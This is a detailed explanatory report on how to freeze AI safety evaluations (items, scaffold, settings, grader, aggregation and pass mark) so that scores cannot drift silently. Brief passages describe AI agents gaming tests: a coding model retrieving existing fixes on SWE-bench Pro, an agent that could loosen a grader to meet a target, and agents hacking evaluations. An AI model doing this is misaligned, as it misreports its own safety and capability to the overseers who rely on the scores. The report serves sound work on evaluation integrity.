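# Freezing Evaluation Harnesses to Prevent Silent Drift in AI Safety Measurement

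## What a safety evaluation is made of, and what freezing it means

A safety evaluation is a test that turns an AI model's behaviour into a number. A developer, regulator or outside tester then compares the number with a pass mark, the score at which a safety decision changes. Freezing the evaluation means fixing every part of it, and recording exactly what each part is, before anyone knows the result. This matters because a result can improve while the model stays just as dangerous, if someone corrects the scoring code, swaps some questions, relaxes the pass mark, or trains the model on the test. Silent drift is a change of this kind in what a score means that the reported number doesn't show.

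This report uses one invented example throughout. A developer has a list of 1,000 harmful requests, such as requests for help with making a nerve agent or stalking a former partner. The developer sends each request to the model once. The harmful-answer rate is the number of harmful answers divided by 1,000. The model passes if the rate is at most 5%, or 50 harmful answers.

Real tests look much like this. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, requires testers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks. A separate test uses at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of them. *How should AI Safety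 Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass-fail proportion like these. It also warns against reading such a proportion as the probability of harm in use. The harmful-answer rate describes 1,000 requests that somebody chose, and real users send a different mix.

### The parts of an evaluation

Even the simple test above has six parts that someone could change: the test items, the scaffold, the model's settings and budget, the grader, the aggregation rule and the pass mark.

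The test items are the requests in their exact wording, with any files or simulated websites that go with them. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control loop through which the model acts during the test. For the 1,000 requests, it may be just a few lines of standing instructions. In a test of whether an AI agent will carry out a harmful task, the scaffold determines whether the agent can open a browser, retry a failed step, or remember what it did an hour earlier.

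Settings include the temperature (how random the choice of each word is), how much the model reasons before it answers, and whether the developer's safeguards are on. The company that runs the model also matters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that answers vary somewhat even at temperature zero. The budget is the number of attempts, the amount of text or the time that the model gets. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that, if a larger budget would still raise the score, testers report the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

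A grader is the rule, program, person or model that determines whether an output passes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the trade-offs. Code is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it is brittle. Model graders can handle free-form text, but their verdicts vary and need checking against human ones. Human experts set the standard of quality, but they are slow and expensive. In the running example, a program that searches for "I can't help with that" will miss refusals worded differently. A model grader will catch those, but it must also determine whether a vague, half-useful recipe counts as harmful.

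Aggregation combines the verdicts on individual answers into one number, and the rule used can change whether a model passes. Suppose that on each try a model has an independent 2% chance of answering any given request harmfully. With one try per request, the failure rate is about 2%. With ten tries per request, where a request counts as failed if any of the ten answers is harmful, the rate is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Both rules are reasonable, because the first measures the risk in a typical single exchange and the second measures the risk from a persistent attacker.

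The field uses "harness" for two different things. Anthropic separates the evaluation harness, which runs the whole test, from the agent harness or scaffold, which lets a model act. OpenAI uses "harness" alone for the model-facing structure, or scaffold. Two teams may therefore both report that the harness stayed fixed and mean different things. In this report, "evaluation harness" means the software that presents items to the model, runs it, grades the output and computes the score, and "scaffold" means the prompts, tools and control loop around the model.

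The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science holds that grading should stay the same from one model to the next, because otherwise a comparison between models picks up differences in judging. It is harder to decide how far prompts and settings should stay the same. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a tester who wants to know the worst that a model can do has to search for whatever draws it out, a process called elicitation. Using an identical scaffold for every model makes for a clean comparison but may understate what some of them can do. A tester who needs to search can still fix beforehand how long the search may last and which items it may use.

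### Training data, test data and sampling error

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes splitting the data as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Developers fit the model to the training data and use the validation data to compare candidate versions and choose settings. They leave the test data alone until they have finished making those choices, then use it to estimate how the model will do on new cases. Test data kept out of training and development in this way is called a holdout.

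The split guards against overfitting, where a model fits the particular examples it has seen, including their accidental features, and does worse on new ones. If the developer adds the 1,000 harmful requests to the training data, each paired with a refusal, the model may learn to refuse only those wordings. It could then score 0% on those requests and still explain the nerve agent to anyone who rephrases the question.

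Testers can also overfit a prompt to the test items, for example by trying thirty prompts on the same items and reporting the best result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration and 70–80% of the items for tuning, and setting aside 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

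Sampling error would remain even if nobody overfitted anything. The 1,000 requests are a sample of all the harmful requests of that kind that people might send. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Safety decisions usually concern generalized accuracy. The sampled requests may happen to be easier or harder than is typical, and the model's responses also vary randomly. Sampling error is the resulting gap between the measured rate and the true one.

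Its typical size is the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from an unseen population and gives the usual formula for a score made of passes and fails, where p is the measured rate and n the number of questions:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000) ≈ 0.0069

So at a measured rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. A model whose true rate is 6% should fail, but it would score 5% or less on about one random draw in ten.

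That calculation assumes 1,000 independent requests. If the list instead holds 200 scenarios in five wordings each, and the model always treats the five wordings alike, the test in effect has 200 questions and the standard error rises to about 1.5 points. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage. Holding items back also raises the standard error. If 750 of the 1,000 requests go to tuning, the remaining 250 give a standard error of about 1.4 points.

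Freezing the items repeats the same sampling error in every run without reducing it. If the 1,000 requests happen to be easy to refuse, every model tested will look somewhat safer than it is. Freezing does help comparisons between models, because some of this error affects both models alike and cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

### What "frozen" means, and what it does not

An evaluation is frozen when its owner has fixed and identified all six parts before anyone knows the result, so that any later change is visible and makes a new version. Fixing the parts without recording them is not enough. Of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 89% use fixed data, yet scores often shift with the random seed, the phrasing of the prompt or the version of the grader. The reviewers therefore ask for verbatim records of system prompts, grading models and scoring rubrics, along with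 the version and settings of the model being tested.

The usual identifier is a version number and a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if any character in the file changes. Without such labels, it is easy to mix old and new results. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026), a position paper that draws on experience building a 3,700-line evaluation harness, reports that unversioned analysis scripts compared scores from incompatible test setups without warning.

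A frozen test can still change. If the grader has a bug, the owner should fix it, label the corrected test version 1.1, and keep its scores separate from those of version 1.0. OpenAI cites the example of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. METR expanded its set of tasks, switched to different testing software, announced both changes, and reran models under the new setup.

People often confuse "frozen" with three other properties. A test is secret if no outsiders see the items, fresh if nobody has used the items before, and reproducible if others who repeat it get the same number. A test can have any one of these four properties without the others.

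- **Frozen only.** A developer runs a published, versioned list of requests, already familiar from twenty earlier models, on a model that it later withdraws. Every part was on record before the run. The items are neither secret nor fresh, and no outsider can obtain the number again.
- **Secret only.** A company keeps its requests in a locked folder and reuses them every month, while an engineer adjusts the grader's instructions and keeps no record. Not even the company could recover last month's score.
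- **Fresh only.** Volunteers at a public event write new requests on the spot and argue about what counts as harmful as the answers come in.
- **Reproducible only.** A developer collects the model's answers to an old public list, tries ten grading rules on them, picks the rule that gives 4.8%, and publishes the answers with the code. Anyone can rerun the code and get 4.8%.

The last case shows why the definition includes the words "before anyone knows the result". Disclosing everything afterwards does not undo a choice that the developer made knowing the result.

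The properties also conflict with each other. China's standard has testers update their question banks at least once a month, which keeps some of the questions fresh, but scores from March and June then come from different tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, notes that rotating items limits their exposure but makes comparison over time harder, and that private holdouts reduce leaks but limit what outsiders can audit. Some designs aim for several properties at once. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam with a hard freeze window for models that outsiders reach only through a company's servers, because the company could otherwise alter the model halfway through. Testers would also send a few items twice to detect changes in a model's behaviour during the exam.

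### Four ways a score loses its meaning

The instrument can change through its code, grader, settings or hardware, which is called instrument drift. Suppose the developer's grading model is updated, the new version marks vague answers as harmless, and the harmful-answer rate falls from 5.6% to 4.7% on the same answers. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found cases of instrument drift on two carefully maintained public leaderboards, and none had triggered an error message. Human graders drift too. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), voters judged unchanged models more harshly month by month, so seventeen of eighteen seemed to get worse.

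The pass mark can move after a test is run, since a developer who sees a result of 5.6% may decide that 6% is a sensible limit. It can also move by design. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, awards most of its grades relative to a reference system. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines "Good" as between 0.5 and 1.5 times that system's share of violating responses. A model with 5% violating responses is "Good" against a reference with 4%, but falls outside that band if the reference is replaced by one with 2%. Readers can account for this only if they know the reference as well as the grade.

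Freezing directly addresses drift in the instrument and the pass mark, because the tester controls both and can fix and record them. It does not directly address the other two kinds of drift and can make both worse.

Freezing a test does not stop a model from becoming fitted to it, and makes fitting easier because the test stays the same. Developers may train on the items, the model may have already met them in text from the internet (contamination), or a team may test one candidate after another on the same 1,000 requests and keep whichever scores best (adaptive reuse). China's standard lists optimising a model against a bank of test questions, then testing it again, as one way to make it safer. This may well work, but if the official assessment draws on the same questions, the score will overstate the gain. Freezing does narrow the explanations for a falling harmful-answer rate to a safer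 model, a fitted model or luck, because the instrument and the pass mark are fixed.

The test can also stop representing the threat. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of safety benchmarks rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges, as the 1,000 requests do. If attackers learn to spread a request over ten innocent-looking messages, the frozen list will contain no examples of this. The model will still score 3% and every file will still match its recorded hash, but the test will miss the misuse that happens in these longer conversations.

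## Freezing the code, the data and the grader

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that calling a new model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on tests that somebody built. The comparison is valid only if both models took the same test, and a change in the software, the computer or the grader can shift a score by more than the real difference between two models.

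### The code and the settings

Evaluation packages are programs with ready-made versions of popular tests, so a tester only has to name a model and a test. Three widely used ones are lm-evaluation-harness from the research group EleutherAI, HELM from Stanford, and Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through all three with nominally the same settings: 300 questions per test, no worked examples in the prompt, the most probable word chosen at every step, and the same random seed. The highest and lowest scores differed by 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and by 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias.

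Each package drew its own 300 questions, but sampling error can explain only a little of this, since the standard error of a score on 300 questions is at most 2.9 points. The packages also measure different things under the same name. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the model's probabilities for the full answers, Inspect compares its probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D, and HELM joins the options to the question and ranks them. All three methods are reasonable. Li and colleagues could not determine how much each difference contributes, because that would require editing the packages' test definitions.

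In a larger experiment they stayed within a single harness and varied the settings. They gave three small open models five tests, using four prompt templates, three ways of choosing words, and zero, three or five worked examples. The harness either read the model's written answer or compared the probabilities of the fixed options. For four of the tests this makes 48 configurations: 36 with written answers and 12 with probabilities. For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the configurations in which the first scored higher (N₊) and those in which the second did (N₋), and computed

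ρ = min(N₊, N₋) / total number of configurations

This is the share of configurations that go against the majority verdict. It is 0 if one model never beats the other, and at most 0.5.

| Test | What it measures | Configurations | Against the majority, for the least stable pair | Model orderings seen, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | repeating misconceptions | 48 | 23 (48%) | 5 |
| BBQ | social bias | 48 | 21 (44%) | 4 |
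| ToxiGen | implicit hate speech | 48 | 17 (35%) | 5 |
| XSTest | refusing harmless requests | 48 | 14 (29%) | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social stereotypes | 12 | 3 (25%) | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, the configuration determined which model in one pair looked more truthful, with configurations split almost evenly between the two. On XSTest, a tester could produce all six rankings of the three models without using an unusual setting, although one ranking appeared only at temperature 0.7, which makes word choice fairly random.

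Fixing one setting sometimes helps a great deal. Using only probability scoring eliminates the reversals on TruthfulQA, but on ToxiGen it leaves a pair that reverses in 5 of 12 configurations, so testers will find it hard to know in advance which settings they can safely leave free. All three models are small (7 to 9 billion parameters) and ran in a compressed 4-bit format. Larger models may well be steadier, but Li and colleagues make no claim about them.

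The compression also affects scores. Repeating 54 of the runs at 16-bit precision typically moved the score by 1.7 points, but one score moved by 20.7.

Small changes in wording can have effects this large. *Know2Guess*, a test by Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), checks whether models answer questions they can answer and admit ignorance on the rest. Meng and colleagues tried three prompts that differ only in phrasing and punctuation. Llama-3-8B did the right thing on 35.5% of questions under the standard prompt and on 44.4% under a more compact one. Qwen2.5-3B scored about 38% under both. A tester who used the standard prompt for one model and the compact prompt for the next could therefore report an improvement that came from the prompt. Subtracting a constant would not correct for this, because the effect differs from model to model.

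To pin the code, the tester records the exact version of the package or, better, the commit, which identifies one saved state of the code. The tester also saves every setting to a file, including those left at their defaults, because a new release of the package can change a default. Bug fixes can also change results. An audit of Li and colleagues' code found eight problems, one of which had been cutting prompts short. They fixed the code, reran everything as version 3.0, and attribute most of the change in their results to fixing the shortened prompts.

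### The test items and the answer key

The questions are the easiest part to freeze, because a hash reveals any change to the file. They may also matter less than the settings. When Li and colleagues scored three random subsets, each with 80% of their TruthfulQA questions, the scores typically fell within 1.5 points of each other and the models' ranking did not change.

An evaluation can skip questions even when the data file is unchanged. The research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, because of infrastructure issues. A model that solves 70% of the 477 would score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

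Gaps like this can change the outcome when the reported rate is close to the pass mark. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 harmful requests time out, and that the model gives harmful answers to 45 of the other 980. The reported rate is 4.6%, which is a pass. If the 20 requests timed out because the model was writing long, detailed, harmful answers, the true rate is 6.5% and the model should fail.

Freezing also preserves mistakes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, another bug-fixing test, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. An answer key can also become wrong without being edited. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the international AAIMES Network, gives the example of a question that asks who the current Prime Minister of Canada is. Once a new prime minister takes office, the file's hash will still match, but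 the grader will mark the right answer wrong.

It therefore makes sense to check the answer key before the freeze, while errors are still easy to correct. For *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote mechanics problems in pairs, one solvable and one made impossible by changing a single fact. They included a problem only if two independent methods agreed on every graded answer to one part in a million, and they froze each set before giving it to any model.

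Few safety questions have answers that a second solver can confirm to six digits. The nearest equivalent is for two people to judge separately whether each request is really harmful and what a passing answer would look like. They should also record borderline cases next to the items they concern. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini et al., 2026), a test of reading handwritten prescriptions, similarly lists the accepted alternatives in each prescription's answer file, since a drug may have several legitimate names. Because the list is in the data and not the scoring code, someone who regrades the same output years later will get the same score and can see why.

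### The machine and its surroundings

An agent that writes code, runs programs and reads web pages depends far more on its surroundings than a model that answers single questions. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, reviewed transcripts from SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix, rather than working one out, in 63% of the problems it solved. When Cursor sealed the record of past code changes and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, widening the gap between the two from about 12 points to 19.

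The models and the task set were the same before and after. An engineer who tightened a firewall for unrelated reasons could accidentally cause a similar drop, and anyone reading the scores would conclude that the models had become worse. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the same accident would make a model look safer.

Scores still vary when nobody changes anything. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. The difference between two single runs of an identical setup therefore has a standard deviation of at least 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so a three-point drop after a server upgrade is weak evidence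 that the upgrade did anything. Averaging five runs before the upgrade and five after reduces that standard deviation to about 0.95 points, and the same drop would then be hard to attribute to chance.

The standard tool for pinning software is a container, which packages a program with the libraries and system files it needs so that it runs the same way on different computers. A container has its own hash, but it does not fix the processor, the numerical precision, the memory and time limits, or anything accessed over a network, so the tester has to record those separately. Time limits matter especially in agent tests, because an agent on a slower machine completes fewer steps before time runs out. Tasks that need web pages can use saved copies, since live pages change.

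### The grader

Changing the program that reads a model's answers can change the score, even when the answers stay the same. Meng and colleagues graded the same stored outputs twice, once with a strict program and once with a lenient one that accepts small formatting errors. Eight of the nine models scored the same both times, but FLAN-T5-Large rose from 8.3% to 12.9%, an increase of more than half. A team that tested the lenient version on only two or three models would probably have concluded that the change was harmless.

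A grader's results also depend on the answer format. In Yang and Wang's test, each reply ended with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve", and the grader counted a problem as rejected if the status was "cannot solve" or the model withheld an answer. Three recent models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected version of the problem, but still wrote "solved". A grader that read the whole reply might have given credit for noticing the flaw. Yang and Wang later retested four models, replacing the label "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, and three solved fewer of the valid ones. The list of permitted answers should therefore be frozen along with the grader.

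Model graders add another problem, because a provider can replace the grader with a new version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) has the most careful measurement of the effect. It covers student essays rather than safety topics such as nerve agents, but the essays have human marks to compare against. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting data. Twelve model judges each marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

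The judges differed most in severity, the gap between their average mark and the human average. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human average and the harshest 189 points below. Yet all twelve had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two judges put essays in a similar order, so taking 100 points off every essay wouldn't change it. Someone choosing a grader by correlation would see little difference between the twelve, though some would fail far more students than others.

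Sunkavalli then compared five pairs of older and newer judges. Severity shifted in all five pairs by more than chance would produce. In the table, a plus sign in the second column means the newer judge is more lenient. The last column gives the 90% interval for the change in weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with human marks that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Change of judge | Shift in average mark | Change in agreement with humans |
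|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

The shifts have no consistent direction, even within one model family. Sonnet became more lenient at one update and much harsher at the next. If a school had switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' marks would have dropped by 133 points with no change in their writing.

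The study refuted its preregistered hypothesis about "silent drift", but this does not show that graders in general are free of the problem. Sunkavalli used the term for an update that changes a judge's severity while its agreement with humans stays the same, so that a tester who monitors only agreement notices nothing. In four of the five updates agreement changed too, and in the Llama case the data were inconclusive. A tester who monitored agreement would therefore have had some warning, but only if they were still collecting human marks. The judge's marks alone give no such warning, so scores still drift silently, in the sense used here, when the judge version changes and the scores are not labelled with it.

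The study offers much weaker evidence on whether a judge can change while its version name stays the same. Its only check was a fixed set of twelve essays, which every judge was to mark at temperature zero on three occasions. No judge's marks changed. But Sunkavalli calculated that a paired comparison on 20 essays would reliably detect only the four larger version shifts, and that detecting the 19-point Opus shift would take about 100, so a check on twelve could easily miss a change of that size. The provider also cut off access to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through the study, after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones.

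In a test of harmful answers, a grader's severity is the point at which it starts to label an answer harmful. The wording of the grader's instructions helps set that point, so the tester has to freeze the wording too. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the instructions, the ranking of graders by severity was fairly stable in Portuguese but not in English. The AAIMES Network therefore asks testers to disclose the grader's prompt and model version, and to say how far humans have checked its verdicts.

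That human check matters because a pinned grader can be consistently wrong. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human reference but failed under one of Sunkavalli's judges. Adjusting that judge's marks using 100 human-marked essays cut these wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes to 16%. Averaging repeated marks from the judge made its results more consistent but did not remove the bias. The grader therefore needs to be calibrated against human marks before it is frozen.

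### A freeze, step by step

*Know2Guess* follows most of the procedure. It has 1,200 questions, of which 240 have no supported answer, so the right response to those is "I don't know". A similar freeze for the list of 1,000 harmful requests would have seven steps.

1. Finish all the tuning on separate development items. Meng and colleagues settled their prompts, answer-reading program and reporting code on 120 questions and kept the other 1,080 for the test.
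2. Compute a hash for every file that can affect the number, and list the hashes in one file, called a manifest. Theirs covered the questions, prompts, model settings, list of planned runs, code that runs the test, grader, and code that computes the final figures.
3. Put the software in a container, and record the hardware and the exact version of the model. Meng and colleagues give a commit for each set of model weights, along with the graphics card and the software versions.
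4. Before each run, feed the grader some answers whose correct verdicts the tester already knows.
5. Run the model and save every raw output in a file that allows additions but no edits. Accept the run only if the hash of the questions matches the manifest and the outputs cover every question exactly once.
6. Grade the saved outputs, with code that uses nothing except the outputs and the answer key.
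7. Give any later change a new version number and an entry in a change log, and keep scores from different versions apart.

The fifth step would catch the 20 requests that timed out. It also removes the temptation to choose which partial results to keep. When a software incompatibility affected part of a run, Meng and colleagues discarded the whole run and started again from the first question.

If the grading model disappears or turns out to be faulty, a tester who saved the outputs can regrade them with a new one and see how much of the change in score comes from the grader. Somil and colleagues built their scorer for this purpose. It takes a stored output and a stored answer key, makes no network calls, and returns the same score each time. A model grader on someone else's server cannot meet that standard, so the tester should save its verdicts with the answers.

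Known-answer checks deserve more effort than they usually get, because ordinary software tests can miss a broken scorer. In *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, Gilda and Gilda describe such a fault in their own harness, which had one part written in Python and another in Go. A default value in one part hid the verdict computed by the other, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Tests of the individual parts and of the parts working together all passed, and the output looked normal. They found the fault only by searching through the database. A check that sent a few deliberate failures through the whole system and looked at the final score would very likely have exposed it on the first day.

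A small check can miss a change in a model grader. In the earlier example, an updated grader lowers the harmful-answer rate from 5.6% to 4.7% by changing its verdict on 9 of 1,000 answers. A random sample of 100 stored answers would contain none of those nine about 40% of the time. The tester can include more borderline answers in the sample, since their verdicts are most likely to flip, or grade all 1,000 again. Regrading them all need not cost much. Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460, or roughly $4 per thousand, though longer answers and stronger graders would cost more.

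A hash can show that two files are identical, but not when either was created. Sunkavalli acknowledges that the record of the frozen protocol was kept in a version control system the author controlled, with no outside party to confirm the date, and that the public copy was posted after data collection had ended. A developer who wants others to believe that the freeze came before the result should publish the manifest's hash beforehand, or deposit it with a regulator or an outside tester. Publishing the hash is possible even when the test is secret, because it doesn't reveal the questions.

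The change log should cover the format of the results as well as the test. Gilda and Gilda revised their results format 13 times in five weeks, each time because an analysis needed a field that nobody had thought to record. This is normal for a new test, and it suggests that a ban on changes would fail. The log should record the date, the reason, the person responsible and the new hash for each change.

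Checksums reveal tampering only if the person who edits the grader can't also edit the manifest, since someone with access to both could change the grader and record a new hash. The team that trains the model has an interest in its score, so it should be able to run the grader but not change it, and a second person should approve every change. The same rule should apply to AI agents that write code for the team, because an agent told to get the harmful-answer rate below 5% could loosen the grader instead of retraining the model. When the agent is itself being tested, the grader and the answer key should stay outside the container in which it acts, and grading should begin only after it has stopped. Epoch AI notes that errors in test environments sometimes allow agents to hack the evaluation.

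None of this made the *Know2Guess* questions good. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word and letter patterns to tell questions that have no answer from those that do. Given one question of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 98% of the time. A model might therefore score well by responding to a question's style, even if it can't detect the limits of its own knowledge. They published this finding with the test, and it applies to every score on that version.

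### When someone else runs the model

Each of these steps assumes that the tester can get a copy of what is to be frozen. This is nearly true for a model that anyone can download, though Meng and colleagues took their copy of Llama-3-8B from a community conversion and do not claim that it matches Meta's original byte for byte. Most of the strongest models run only on their owners' servers, so the tester has to trust that the name on the service still refers to the same model. Several of the names that Sunkavalli used were aliases that the provider could point to something else, so each measured shift may reflect new weights, new serving software or both.

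*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examines whether an outsider could use public documents to trace a published safety evaluation to the system that users reach. Doing so requires a version label on the model that the developer evaluated, a matching label that users can see when they call the service, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation or limit what the old one covers. None of the 13 providers studied, seven that develop models and six that host them, supplied all three.

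The same study tested deployed systems and found that behaviour varied between services offering DeepSeek V3, a model with public weights, and between languages within a single service. Another test repeated fixed queries over 30 days and found variation over time. According to the study, without a public link between the evaluated model and the served one, outsiders cannot tell whether a difference comes from the weights, a hidden prompt, a filter or the hosting software. The DeepSeek result also means that public weights help only users who know how the host runs them.

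Even if a developer freezes the harmful-request test perfectly and reports 3%, that figure describes one system on one date. Six months later, a user may be talking to a model with a different hidden prompt and a new filter. These changes could make it safer or more dangerous, and the frozen files can't show which. A tester can partly address this by recording the date, the provider and any version label the service returns, and by resending a fixed set of requests at regular intervals. A change in the answers would show that the deployed system had changed, though not how, and would be a reason to rerun the whole test.

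Gilda and Gilda would go further and put an expiry date on every score. They suggest that a verdict from casual human raters might last weeks and a controlled human study months. An expired score would count as uncertain rather than disproved. They concede that teams could game the dates by rerunning an old test without really improving it. For hosted models, even that rerun has some value because the system may have changed since the last test. The suggested lifetimes are rough guesses, and testers would get a better signal if providers announced every change to their deployed models.

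## Fixing the pass mark before the result is known

A developer can freeze every file in an evaluation and still decide afterwards what counts as passing. Matching hashes show that the requests, the grader and the saved answers are unchanged, but not when the developer chose the pass rule, unless that rule was in the frozen files too.

### Three ways to pass with 5.6%

Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 56 of the 1,000 requests. That rate of 5.6% is above the 5% pass mark, so the model fails. The team then looks harder at the result and finds three things it could reasonably have done differently.

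The grader rates each answer from 0 to 10 for harmfulness, and the team has been counting 5 and above as harmful. Eight of the 56 answers counted as harmful scored exactly 5, and they are vague enough that many readers would not be concerned by them. Moving the cutoff to 6 leaves 48 harmful answers, or 4.8%.

The team could also drop ambiguous requests. A question about opening a locked car, for example, may come from a thief or the car's owner. Suppose reviewers find 30 such requests, and ten of the harmful answers were replies to them. Dropping them leaves 46 harmful answers to 970 requests, or 4.7%.

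Or it could calculate a rate for each category and average those. Suppose the model gave harmful answers to 48 of the 600 requests about weapons, 4 of the 200 about stalking and 4 of the 200 about fraud. The rates are 8%, 2% and 2%, and their average is 4.0%. There is a decent argument for averaging this way, since otherwise the largest category dominates the score, and it may be the largest only because weapons requests were easy to write.

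Each change might be right, but the team looked for problems only because the model failed. If the model had scored 4.4%, nobody would have reread the borderline answers, even though a second look could just as easily have found harmful ones that the grader had missed.

Suppose this selective second look always gives the team a defensible way to bring a result of up to 5.6% under the mark. A model whose true rate is 6% then passes whenever it gives 56 or fewer harmful answers, which happens about 33% of the time, compared with about 10% under the original rule.

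### Forking paths and preregistration

Statisticians know this problem from published research. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argued that researchers can have a multiple-comparisons problem even if they perform only one analysis. The problem is usually associated with fishing, where someone runs twenty analyses and reports the one that worked, but it also affects honest researchers who run a single analysis and settle its details after seeing the data. They would have made different choices with different data, so there are many potential comparisons even though few were actually made.

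The paths include decisions about which data to keep. In *questions about too good to be true*, Gelman (2014) pointed out that the researchers in one published study had been free to choose which cases to exclude, which comparisons to make and which colours to study, and had preregistered none of these choices. Deciding whether to keep the 30 ambiguous requests is a choice of the same kind.

Gelman (2016) argued, in a comment on the American Statistical Association's statement about p-values, that to compute a valid p-value you need to know what analyses the researchers would have done had the data been different. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect.) The same goes for the 10% figure above, which is correct only if the team would have applied the same rule to every possible result. An outsider can't check that,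 and the team may not know either.

The usual remedy is preregistration, which Sunkavalli used for the study of essay graders. The registered plan answers Gelman's question because it specifies what the researchers will do whatever the results are.

A page or two would be enough for the harmful-request test. It would give the grader's cutoff, the averaging formula and the treatment of requests that time out. It would name the person who may exclude an item and require them to decide without seeing the model's answer. It would also cover what happens if the model fails, including how many times the developer may retrain it and try again.

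Under preregistration, the team can still publish the 4.8% next to the 5.6%, as long as it labels the 4.8% as a figure it arrived at after seeing the result and bases the verdict on the registered rule.

### What a 5% mark lets through

A registered rule can still be ambiguous. "The model passes at 5%" might mean that the measured rate must be at most 5%, or it might set the stricter requirement that the test give good evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

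If each request independently has a probability p of drawing a harmful answer, and the rule allows at most c harmful answers, the chance of passing is the binomial sum

P(pass) = Σ C(1000, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0, 1, …, c

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 1,000. The lenient rule has c = 50. For the strict rule, suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. Then c has to be small enough that a model at exactly 5% would pass no more than 5% of the time. The largest number that works is 38, since allowing 39 would let such a model through about 6% of the time.

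| True harmful-answer rate | Chance of passing with a limit of 50 | Chance of passing with a limit of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 4% | 95% | 41% |
| 5% | 54% | 4% |
| 6% | 10% | 0.1% |

The strict rule cuts the chance of passing a model at 6% from one in ten to roughly one in 800. But it also fails a model at 4% more often than not, even though that model meets the standard. A developer with such a model faces a delay and perhaps unnecessary retraining, and will be strongly tempted to run the test again.

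Which mistake is worse depends on what the test is for. If the requests concern nerve agents, holding back a good model for a month seems minor compared with releasing a bad one. For a test of rudeness, I expect most people would prefer the lenient rule.

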